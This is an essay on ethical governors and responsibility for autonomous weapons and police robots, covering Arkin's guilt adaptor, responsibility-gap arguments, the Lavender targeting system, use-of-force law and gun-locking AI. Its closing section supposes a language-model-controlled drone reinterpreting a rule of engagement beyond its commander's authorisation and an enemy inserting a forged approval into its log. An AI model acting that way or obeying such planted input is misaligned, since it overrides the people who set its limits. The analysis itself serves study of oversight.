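In the reported simulation, an unmanned helicopter with bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrolled between two kill zones. It bombed its first target after predicting no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground forces then found that two civilians had died, and the robot detected that a nearby building was badly damaged. The adaptor calculated

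0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75,

which was enough to disable the bombs. The sum contains no θ, which amounts to setting it at zero. At the second target the robot used its missiles and again caused more civilian casualties than it had predicted. Guilt reached the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

The infinite weight in this formula can cause a programming error. In standard computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives the value "not a number", and a test of whether that value exceeds a threshold is always false. A literal translation of the formula into code would therefore never disable a weapon. The prototype evidently avoided this error, but a later programmer could still make it.

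### Harm that the robot predicted

The adaptor's main weakness is that it responds to harm beyond what the robot predicted, rather than to total harm. If the robot predicts five civilian deaths and causes five, then *d* − *d̂* = 0, and it accrues no guilt unless someone criticises it. It could repeatedly make the same strike and keep the use of all its weapons. The governor's damage estimator is meant to stop excessive strikes beforehand, but if its limits are too generous, the adaptor won't reveal that.

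The published description is slightly inconsistent. In its table of weights, any civilian casualty adds a small amount of guilt, but its rule for increasing guilt requires more harm than predicted. Even if the table takes precedence, the effect is tiny. With the prototype's numbers, five correctly predicted civilian deaths would add 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to the robot's guilt, which would reach 100 only after 27 such strikes and 135 civilian deaths.

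Military necessity also lowers the scaling factor *a*, which weakens the governor's response to a bad strike. With *a* at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the invented robot above would lose all its weapons after four bad strikes rather than three. Because military necessity also raises the amount of civilian harm that the governor accepts, an officer who overrates a mission both raises that limit and weakens the response when a strike exceeds it.

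The robot also needs data on the harm it caused. In the simulation, soldiers nearby counted the dead. A drone far behind enemy lines may record no deaths because nobody has searched the rubble, and its guilt value will then stay at zero.

Taking away bombs also does not fix a robot that mistakes farmers for soldiers, since it can still shoot them with its gun. The adaptor applies to one robot at a time, although 100 drones with the same software are likely to share its faults. A drone that destroys itself on impact will never make a second strike, so the overseers would need a total for the whole fleet of such weapons. The review after the mission could help by adding prohibitions, but the researchers had not yet implemented it.

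Even with these faults, an adaptor is better than none. It can only make the robot less destructive, so at worst it could disarm a robot that its army needs.

### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

These mechanisms record who accepted responsibility, but it may still be unfair to blame that person. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines leave nobody whom we could fairly blame:

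1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manufacturer controls the design, and the manual tells the operator how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
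4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast or has better information than a person.
5. Therefore it will cause some harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the system to do this, and it has no fault in the usual sense, because it learns by trial and error and has to make some errors.

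Matthias exempts machines that store their knowledge as explicit rules, since people can inspect and correct the rules. Arkin and colleagues use this exemption in their defence. Their governor does not learn, and the adaptor's changes to the rules take effect only between missions, after the advisor has explained them to the operator. But this defence covers only the ethical components. A robot that recognises people with a neural network still relies on knowledge that nobody can read, even if engineers freeze the network before the robot leaves the factory.

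The third premise is the most doubtful. A lift company cannot predict which passenger will wait too long, but it can measure how often this happens. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic does not rule out a particular error. That seems too strict. A man who fires a gun into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit, but we blame him because he knew the risk.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It is not a mistake. The machine has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the killing. His argument runs as follows:

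1. An army may fight only by means that normally leave someone who can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its designers and the officer who deploys it control what it does.
3. It would therefore be unfair to blame either the designers or the officer for the bombing.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

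Sparrow defends the first premise partly by appealing to respect for the enemy, which brings his case close to the argument from dignity. He thinks we treat people like vermin if nobody is held responsible for killing them. Their families should be able to learn who was responsible and why, and the law of war would lose much of its force if there were nobody to prosecute. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

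He does not deny that an army could decide to hold the officer responsible. But *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes him as saying that this would sometimes mean blaming officers for actions they had no control over. And a machine complex enough to suffer under punishment would probably be a moral being itself, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would have no moral advantage.

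Sparrow's argument covers only future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values and can revise them. He writes that "fire and forget" weapons, which find or follow a target without supervision, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The drone at Zaporizhzhia, which looked for types of object that its makers had trained it to recognise, is closer to those weapons than to the aircraft he imagines.

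### Replies to the gap

Arkin and colleagues think the problem of assigning blame can be solved if people openly accept responsibility at every stage. This makes it harder to shift blame afterwards, but typing her name gives an operator no additional control over the robot. She accepts a known risk if the advisory software has shown her how often the robot misidentifies people, but otherwise she may only be agreeing to take the blame.

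In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The hierarchy already spreads responsibility over many people, none of whom needs to have controlled every act.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) attack Sparrow's second and third premises with a comparison he used himself. Child soldiers have some autonomy but not enough to be fully responsible for what they do. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, was still responsible for what the children he abducted and armed did. More generally, people who give a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it are responsible for the result. The same should apply to commanders and politicians who send out robots that are not quite competent.

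Simpson and Müller then accept a smaller responsibility gap. A bridge's tolerance level is how reliably it must withstand certain loads and conditions. We blame the engineer if the bridge collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, and the driver if someone takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger was better spent elsewhere.

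For robots, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in the conditions the authorities had approved them for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfilled them, a robot might still kill, for instance, one civilian for every 100 combatants it attacked, and nobody would be to blame. Someone might still be responsible in a weaker sense, as a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect of a drug it was right to sell.

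They argue that this is acceptable only under two conditions. The risk of unjust death that enemy civilians face from a force that includes robots (*r*₂) must be lower than the risk they face from an all-human force (*r*₁). *r*₂ must also be as low as is technologically feasible.

One could object that the army removes the risk to its own soldiers while civilians on the other side, who never agreed to this, still bear some. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians are still better off than they would be without the robots. They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam adds a new danger because it might burst, but if the villagers are less likely to drown with it than without it, they have reason to want it.

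The reply is convincing if the conditions hold, but that is hard to know without published error rates. The comparison must also cover the whole war rather than each strike. Suppose human pilots carry out 100 strikes, 5% of which unjustly kill a civilian, and robots carry out 300 strikes with a rate of 3%. The robots kill nine civilians and the pilots five, even though each robot strike is safer. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the related worry that robots may make countries too willing to go to war, and do not claim to have answered it. They recommend regulating the robots rather than banning them.

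### Tracing a decision and answering for it

A well-designed robot could record more about a killing than any soldier remembers: the sensor data, the rules that applied, the names of the people who authorised the mission and the time of each override. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, uses "traceability" for the ability to reconstruct a decision from such records, and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a human being who must answer for the consequences. A perfect log might show that a classifier scored a farmer at 96% against a threshold of 95%, but not whether anyone should have sent that classifier to a farming district.

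Filler argues that any gap in responsibility results from what institutions choose or neglect to do, not from the machines themselves. A navy captain can lose her command if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Similarly, a commander should not use a weapon if she cannot reasonably predict what it will do. Filler warns that leaders may use the machine's output to shield themselves from moral responsibility, while the blame falls on operators who had little practical power to intervene.

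The captain's case is only a partial answer to Sparrow's argument. Losing a command is a professional sanction, and we can justify it without showing that she did anything wicked. Convicting an officer of a war crime normally requires proof of what she intended or knew. If she deployed a well-tested robot with due care and it still killed people who were surrendering, she probably committed no crime. Her state may still owe compensation, and her superiors may have to explain the decision in public. So an army can always make sure that somebody answers for a death, even if nobody deserves punishment for it, as is the case with many deaths in wars fought only by people.

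### Human judgement under Directive 3000.09

Sparrow agreed that requiring a human to approve each lethal decision would avoid the gap for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement as battles became faster, although the manager of a US Army robotics programme assured him that humans would approve every lethal decision.

American policy does not contain that assurance. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, but neither version defines the "appropriate" levels of human judgement that it requires. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the American government explained that the word was flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is true of a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. But the flexibility also makes the standard hard to enforce, because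 someone can defend almost any arrangement as appropriate.

The directive's more specific requirements resemble parts of Arkin's design. Operators must have an interface they can understand, a view of the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The deputy secretary of defense can also override part of the policy itself, by waiving the senior review of a new autonomous weapon when the military need is urgent.

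The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 wording. Both published versions govern weapons, so software that only recommends targets to people falls largely outside them, even if those people approve nearly every recommendation.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known account of such software concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

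Officers approved Lavender's targets and other people carried out the strikes, so Lavender is not an autonomous lethal robot. But according to the investigation, one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

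Officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake. The human check for a man's voice would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a wrongly marked man, such as a police officer, a militant's relative or someone with the same name as a militant.

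Some of the most important decisions had little to do with the software. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times later reported an October 2023 order that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement. People set that limit, just as people would have to fill in the harm table in Arkin's governor. If a robot with that governor had followed the limit perfectly, predicted 20 civilian deaths and killed 20 civilians, its guilt value would not have increased.

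The Israeli military rejected much of the account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how typical the 20-second reviews were. But both accounts could be partly right, because the military mainly described what its procedures required, while the officers described what they did.

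Records of the reviews could settle much of this dispute. A system can log how long an officer looked at each target, what evidence she opened and how often she rejected a recommendation. If she approves 99% of recommendations after 20 seconds each, her commanders know that they don't have a human check, whatever the procedure requires. They could then give her more time, fewer targets or the authority to demand better evidence. If they did none of these, the log would be evidence that they had known about the problem.

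## Police robots and the use of deadly force

Police officers may kill only as a last resort against a grave and imminent threat. They may not shoot someone for belonging to a group, even a violent one. Israeli officers could have established more reliably who was a militant if they had spent an hour on each name on Lavender's list, but such a finding would not allow police to shoot anyone.

### Why a military code cannot be reused

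A soldier may usually shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or retreating, because the enemy's status makes him a lawful target. *Defending the Boundary*, a Geneva Academy study of the law on autonomous weapons, contrasts this "categorical killing" with the duty under human rights law to individuate force, which means justifying it by what a particular person is doing.

Several parts of Arkin's military governor are unsuitable for a police robot. The governor fires only when an obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, whereas police rules permit shooting in narrow circumstances and hardly ever require it. A police robot would also have to omit the governor's table of acceptable collateral damage, because no police standard accepts the deaths of two customers to stop a bank robber.

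The proportionality test is also different for police. The enemy soldier's death does not count in the military test, whereas police force must be proportionate to the danger the suspect poses, so his life counts. A robot that applied the military test to a shoplifter in an empty car park would find no civilian harm even if it killed him.

### The international and American standards

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which guides governments but is not a treaty. Police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may fire at people only in these circumstances, and only when less extreme means are insufficient:

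- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life
- to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop his escape.

Intentional killing must meet the stricter test of being "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Programmers should have a robot apply this test to every shot, because even a shot aimed at a leg can kill.

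The principles also rule out the kind of emergency override that Arkin and colleagues took from Walzer, because neither political instability nor any other public emergency can justify departing from them. A police robot should therefore have a stop button, but no procedure for ordering it to fire after its governor has blocked the shot.

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court treated a fatal shooting as a seizure in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). In 1974 a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, saw Edward Garner run from a burgled house and stop at a fence. Hymon was "reasonably sure" that Garner was unarmed, but shot him in the back of the head to keep him from escaping. Garner was 15 and was carrying a purse and ten dollars taken from the house.

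In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent his escape and they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. They must also give a warning "where feasible". To apply this rule, a machine would have to predict whether a suspect could escape and what he might do afterward. A drone with a heat camera could have followed Garner over the fence he was climbing when an officer shot him, so shooting him would not have been necessary.

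The American rule is looser than the international one. It can allow police to shoot a fleeing man because they have probable cause to believe he has already committed a violent crime. But states can demand more than this constitutional minimum, as California has since 2020. A robot's overseers should adopt the stricter standard, particularly since the robot may be able to keep following the man.

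FindLaw's *Graham v. Connor* describes the 1989 case that set the general test for police force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, made an officer suspicious by hurrying out of a shop when he saw the queue. Graham later ran around a car twice and passed out. Officers assumed he was drunk, handcuffed him and refused him the juice. He ended up with a broken foot. The Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Relevant facts include how serious the crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or fleeing.

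The officer's motives are irrelevant to this test, which makes it easier for a machine to meet than the doctrine of double effect. The machine would still have to interpret the suspect's behaviour, and software trained to detect drunkenness might have made the same mistake about Graham.

A police robot would also have to weigh many facts without a formula. The Ninth Circuit's *Particular Rights Fourth Amendment Unreasonable Seizure of Person Excessive Force*, a model jury instruction, lists at least ten factors, including how long the officers had to decide and how many lives were at risk. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule*, from the federal police training centres, quotes the Supreme Court's warning that reasonableness is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". The same judgment makes allowance for officers who must decide in a split second. It does so because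 people think slowly under stress, and courts should hesitate to extend that allowance to a robot whose owners had months to decide how it would respond.

Lower courts had tried to simplify the test by looking only at the moment of danger. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and started firing two seconds later. He shot twice and killed Barnes. The Court held that judges must also consider everything relevant that happened before those two seconds, and repeated that the law contains no "on/off switch". It did not decide how far it counts against an officer that he created the danger.

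An ethical governor can only permit or block a shot, so it cannot reproduce this test. But it can enforce a simpler rule that permits only shots almost certain to pass the test. This rule would also block some lawful shots.

### A governor's decision about an armed suspect

Suppose that police send an autonomous robot into an office building. A caller has reported a man in a grey coat firing a rifle. On the second floor the robot finds a man in a grey coat who is holding something long and dark and facing three people. The robot has a loudspeaker, a bright light, an electric stun device and a gun. Its governor could check the following conditions:

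1. **Identity.** The robot must recognise that this man is the attacker. He might be an armed guard or a plain-clothes officer, and an officer aiming at the gunman looks much like the gunman aiming at a victim. A matching coat is weak evidence. If the robot is in doubt, it holds its fire and asks the officers outside where their colleagues are.
2. **Imminence.** It must recognise that the object is a gun and that the man is about to shoot someone. Following *Barnes*, it should also remember what he did earlier. If he has just shot a person, raising the rifle means one thing, but if he has told the police that he wants to hand it in, it may mean another. If the robot is in doubt, it keeps watching or moves to get a better view.
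3. **Warning.** It must identify itself as a police robot, order him to drop the gun and give him time to obey. It then has to recognise whether he has understood, since he may be deaf or speak another language, and whether he is complying. Putting down a rifle involves moving it, which could look like taking aim. If the robot is in doubt, it repeats the warning with lights and gestures. It may skip the warning only if the delay would probably cost someone else's life.
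4. **Less harmful means.** It must recognise whether the light, the stun device or its own body in the doorway could stop him in time. If the robot is in doubt and nobody is about to die, it tries them.
5. **Bystanders.** It must recognise who is near the man and who might be behind him, including behind walls that a bullet could penetrate. If it cannot see an area, it treats the area as occupied and does not fire towards it.

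With *h* for the man and *t* for the time, the rule is:

Fire(*h*, *t*) is permissible only if the robot can establish Attacker(*h*), Imminent(*h*, *t*), NoLesserMeans(*h*, *t*) and Clear(*t*), and either Warned(*h*, *t*) or NoTimeToWarn(*t*).

Unlike Arkin's governor, this rule requires evidence that the surroundings are clear. The robot must also recheck the conditions before every shot, because a man who drops his rifle after the first shot is no longer an imminent threat. After the shooting stops, it should call for medical help, which the United Nations principles require at the earliest possible moment.

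The fourth condition is the hardest to prove because it requires showing that something does not exist. The robot can check every tool on its list, but a human negotiator might think of something that isn't on it.

The robot also cannot be certain how well each weapon would work. Suppose that its stun device would stop the attacker 70% of the time and its gun 90% of the time. Choosing the stun device would raise the victim's risk by 20 percentage points, but the robot's gun would probably kill the attacker. A robot that minimised expected deaths would choose the stun device. Police law does not require this, because the attacker, unlike the victim, can end the danger by dropping his gun. But the law also sets no figure for how much extra risk the victim must bear, so the overseers would have to choose one.

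### A robot has no life to defend

Police often justify a shooting by saying that the officer feared for his life. This justification does not apply to a robot. If the man in the office aims at the robot, he threatens only equipment, and the robot may not shoot him to save itself. If a robot had been clinging to Barnes's car, the danger of falling off would not have justified firing.

The exception for warnings also becomes narrower. Officers may omit a warning that would put them at undue risk, but a robot can give one even if it might be shot. It can also approach to see whether the dark object is an umbrella, and it can use a stun device at a distance that would be dangerous for a human officer.

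A robot may also be able to wait longer than an officer before shooting. Suppose a man needs 0.4 seconds to raise a gun and fire, and an officer needs 0.7 seconds to react. To prevent the shot, the officer must start reacting 0.3 seconds before the gun moves, so he has to guess what the man intends. A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds could watch the gun rise for 0.3 seconds before reacting. This advantage depends on a fast and reliable classifier, and it disappears if the first bullet does not stop the man.

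An attack on the robot can still endanger people. Destroying it may expose officers sheltering behind it, and someone who overpowers it may take its gun. The governor should allow force only if the threat to those people meets every condition. A simpler way to prevent the second danger is to send the robot in without a gun.

Because a robot feels no fear, it is useful to police even if it never shoots. At a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, police waited 77 minutes before confronting a gunman who killed 19 children and two teachers. An unarmed robot could have entered sooner, shown officers where the gunman was and distracted him.

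### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known killing by a police robot involved no autonomous decision. On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers during a protest and took refuge in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot and drove it close to him. They detonated the explosives early on 8 July, killing him. Perlongo (2016), in *What Ethics Should Guide the Use of Robots in Policing?*, wrote that the decision appeared unprecedented.

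Police chief David Brown said the man was heavily armed and still a threat, MercatorNet reported. Its article argues that only the method was new, since police already had procedures for deciding when lethal force is appropriate. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

Imminence is the most debatable condition in this case. The man had said he wanted to kill more officers, and an assault would have exposed them to his fire. But he was cornered, and with the robot, nobody needed to approach him. A robot that could deliver explosives could perhaps have delivered tear gas, or police could have waited. Police had little time to prepare an alternative that night, but departments that plan for robots in advance have less excuse for having only explosives to send.

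San Francisco debated such planning in public. A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials for their military-style equipment. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could authorise such use. The police said they had no plans to put guns on the robots, which were also remotely controlled, but might fit them with explosives.

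After protests and national attention, the board reversed itself on 6 December, temporarily banning lethal use and sending the question back to a committee. The original policy's text contained most of the right conditions, so the board reversed it mainly because it judged that residents did not want the police to have this power.

### Police drones and laws in 2025 and 2026

Most police drones carry cameras. In 2025 American regulators made it easier for police to fly them beyond the pilot's sight, so that a drone can reach an emergency before a patrol car. Since 2018 federal law has forbidden flying an armed drone without special authorisation. State laws differ on weapons meant to incapacitate. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not tasers or pepper spray, while Illinois's 2023 law on drones sent to emergencies bans both kinds.

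Companies are also developing drones to incapacitate attackers. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a drone with a stun device in June 2022 and suspended the project within days, when nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, offers schools small drones that remote pilots can fly at a gunman to distract him, ram him or hit him with pepper projectiles. Florida funded a trial in 2025. People control these drones, and there appears to be no public case of a police robot killing someone without a human deciding that it should.

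Software may use less lethal weapons too readily because each mistake does less harm, though these weapons seem a better place to begin than lethal ones. In his 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, described a German system that releases tear gas automatically if someone ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. Such a system doesn't check whether the person is a threat, so it would gas a lost child who could not understand the warning.

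European law also limits how a police robot could identify people. Since February 2025 the EU has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as preventing a specific and imminent threat to life. A robot could not legally scan every face in a station just in case someone there was dangerous.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that autonomous weapons will be used in law enforcement as well as in war, and notes that human rights law applies in both. But the Geneva talks on these weapons take place under a convention on weapons of war, so a treaty agreed there might not cover policing.

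### Guns that refuse to fire

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI should guard guns, so that a person could fire one only when it was ethically permissible. They applied the idea to the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In their alternative history, the AI has data on the rifle in the attacker's car, including where and for what purposes he may use it. When he tries to position the rifle in the car park, the AI, which has already alerted the Texas Rangers, rules out self-defence and locks the weapon. If he continues the attack with a knife, the Rangers can shoot him, because the AI guarding their guns finds that the doctrine of double effect permits it.

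Before locking the rifle, the AI had to prove that agent *a*, the attacker, ought not to perform α, the act of firing. It used a principle of the form

Φ → O(*a*, ¬α),

where Φ says that α would leave an innocent person unable to pursue any of their goals ever again. This is the researchers' account of why killing is wrong. If the AI proves the prohibition and cannot prove that double effect overrides it, it locks the gun.

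Their logic also needs to define what it means to prevent someone from achieving a goal. One person does this to another only if he knows what the other wants and intends, knows that the other's plan will work unless he blocks it, knows that his action will block it, and performs the action. This definition fits a mass shooting badly because a man who fires into a crowd of strangers may know nothing about their plans. Programmers would have to add that everyone wants to go on living and that the shooter knows this.

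The researchers implemented the reasoning only in simulations, not in a working gun with the sensors it would need. Proving that a police weapon should stay unlocked took three seconds on an Apple laptop, without special optimisation. Felix fired two seconds after stepping onto the car. If a police gun stayed locked until its AI finished such a proof, an officer could die waiting, although faster hardware might solve this part of the problem.

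They also answer several objections, including that the AI could simply enforce the law. They reply that their logic can represent legal duties too, but that they want AI to act ethically even where local law is very bad. That could be valuable under a murderous regime, but in a democracy it would let a gun's designers overrule the legislature. A police weapon there should therefore be bound by public law, with any stricter rules approved openly.

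Another objection is that criminals would use guns without AI. The men who attacked the Paris magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 had rifles bought legally in Slovakia, then modified and smuggled into France. Bringsjord and his co-authors reply that AI outside the weapons, in a city full of sensors, could have noticed the attackers on their way and intervened. But this would require watching everyone. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people, some of whom might then face armed police.

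They answer the objection that hackers could remove the AI by saying that engineers could build the ethical controls into unchangeable hardware, though they concede that this needs a longer discussion. They would extend the idea to cars, which could be designed not to start for drunk drivers. Drunk driving killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2017. This is a much easier task than controlling a gun, which cannot measure intent the way a car can measure alcohol.

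### Heyns's case against autonomous force

Heyns thought that there were even stronger reasons to oppose autonomous weapons in policing than in war. He argued that police, unlike an army facing enemies, have a duty to protect the public, including the suspect. Officers therefore have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each case, including what the person intends. He doubted that machines could understand human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour well enough to choose the right level of force.

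He added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he said that even remotely controlled systems are poorly suited to an officer's duties, which include helping people in need and keeping force as low as possible.

He also feared that force from a machine would insult people as well as injure them, giving the example of police using unmanned systems against striking miners. In his own country, South Africa, police shot dead 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012. People there might well have felt even greater contempt if machines had fired the shots. This part of his case depends on the wider argument from dignity.

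The objection about capture is the weakest, because it depends on what the robot carries. A robot can bring a telephone to a barricaded man, block a door or keep him in view until he surrenders. The objection about judgement is much stronger, because it applies to every condition in the office example that depends on a person's intentions, and better cameras alone would not answer it.

Heyns accepted machine autonomy that leaves a person in meaningful control, so his position is more compatible with the gun-guarding proposal than it first appears. The AI in El Paso can withhold force but never shoots anyone, and a human officer must still decide to fire. If the AI wrongly leaves a gun unlocked, the public is usually no worse off than today. If it wrongly locks one, it may leave someone defenceless, so it needs a much lower error rate before anyone fits it to a weapon carried for self-defence.

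Police also need full autonomy less than armies do. Officers are usually outside the building the robot is in, and few suspects can jam the radio link. If the link fails, the robot can stop shooting and keep recording. The best police design therefore seems to be a robot that a person controls, with a governor that can block the person's shots but cannot fire on its own.

### The policed public as overseers

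In a democracy, the people a police robot might shoot help choose its code. Enemy civilians have no say in an army's rules of engagement, which are often secret. A police code should be public, including its thresholds for deadly force and its list of less harmful means, so that residents can object before anyone dies. Some tactical details could stay confidential.

However, voting is not enough, because a majority could approve robots that police would use mostly in neighbourhoods where few of its members live. The people most likely to encounter these robots need rights that a council cannot vote away, and a way to enforce them. The United Nations principles give people affected by police force, or their dependants if they die, access to an independent process that includes the courts. They also make superiors responsible if they knew, or should have known, of unlawful force and did not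 do all they could to stop it.

Garner's father sued the officer, the police department and the city. An appeals court found Hymon immune because he had relied in good faith on Tennessee's statute, and told the trial court to consider whether the city was liable for a "policy or custom". The code a city approved for an autonomous robot would probably count as a policy, and American cities do not share their officers' immunity. The family of someone killed by a robot might therefore have a clearer defendant than Garner's father had, despite the alleged responsibility gap. The family would need the robot's recordings, rules and error rates to prove their case, so the city should refuse to buy from any manufacturer that will not let a court see them.

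The principles also protect officers who refuse an unlawful order to shoot. Under them, obedience is no defence for officers who carry out a manifestly unlawful order when they could have refused. A robot cannot refuse on grounds of conscience if its governor contains the wrong rule, so an officer who declines to send it in should have the same protection.

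## Binding learned models to an ethical code

An officer deciding whether to send in a robot can first read the rules in its governor. If a language model, a program that produces text, controls the robot, she can read what people wrote for the model but not what it learned. Developers shape the model's behaviour by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and she won't find a rule against shooting prisoners written in any of those numbers.

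### What has changed since 2006

Bringsjord and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to explain why they needed logic. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. In 2006 nobody could simply give a robot this sentence and tell it to comply. The researchers sketched a translation, which in Horty's notation reads:

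For every robot *x*, human *y* and state of affairs *p*, if *p* is injurious to *y*, then Ought(*x*, ¬*p*).

Taken literally, the formula requires every robot to prevent every injury to every human, including injuries it cannot prevent. A current language model can apply the original sentence to a case and point out that nobody can "allow" a harm they could not have stopped.

Machines also need less help with reasoning. In the 2006 method, people took over when the theorem prover got stuck. Language models can now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, though he had not yet examined it. In a robot, the model could search for a proof that an action is permissible and the small program could check it, so nobody would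 have to trust the model's reasoning. But the program would still accept a valid proof based on a false report or a badly translated rule.

Learned models have also made it harder to find the cause of a bad decision. When a robot reasons from stored formulas, an engineer can find the formula behind the decision and correct it. She can ask a language model to explain its decision, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the decision. The 2006 paper argued that ethicists never try to reduce their theories to "sub-symbolic form", such as numbers, and training does something close to that. The three researchers allowed that someone might control robots without logic, although they could not see how.

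Suppose a rule of engagement forbids strikes within 500 metres of a school without the brigade commander's approval. On a Saturday morning, the commander approves a strike on a rocket launcher near a school. At noon, a drone finds a different launcher 300 metres from the same school. She has not approved a strike on this one, so the drone must hold its fire. Engineers could try to bind the drone's model to the rule by training, by written instructions, or by placing a separate program between the model and the weapon.

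### Training the model on the code

Training on a code works roughly like this:

1. The overseers write the code.
2. Engineers produce thousands of situations that it covers, and the model answers each one several times.
3. People, or another model that has read the code, grade the answers.
4. A training program adjusts the model's numbers to make highly graded answers more likely.
5. Engineers test the model on new situations.

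Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, uses a model to judge answers against written principles.

The trained model would probably hold its fire near the school, because most good answers in similar examples would have done so. But training reinforces whatever separates good answers from bad ones. If every example that mentioned an approval ended in a strike, the model may have learned that any approval is enough. If the graders were more lenient about empty buildings, it may have learned that the rule doesn't apply at weekends, when the school is empty. Engineers can find such errors only by testing, which Bringsjord wanted to replace with proof.

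Training is also too slow for mission rules. A commander may change a distance limit from 500 metres to 800 in an afternoon, and nobody will retrain a model for that. Training suits lasting rules better, such as the ban on attacking civilians, but developers still have to check whether the model has learned them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on training the model's values and another on whether it obeys restrictions.

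### Giving the model written instructions

Engineers can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and put the rules of engagement at the start of its input text before each decision, followed by the sensor reports and message log. The model outputs an action, and other software sends it to the drone.

A commander can read these instructions and change them in a minute, but nothing forces the model to follow them. Near the school, the model might treat the 8:10 approval as covering the second launcher. It might also infer that the strike is consistent with the rule, because the rule exists to protect children and no children are at school on a Saturday. The commander did not authorise the drone to reinterpret the rule this way. An enemy who could insert a forged approval into the log could get around the rule even more easily.

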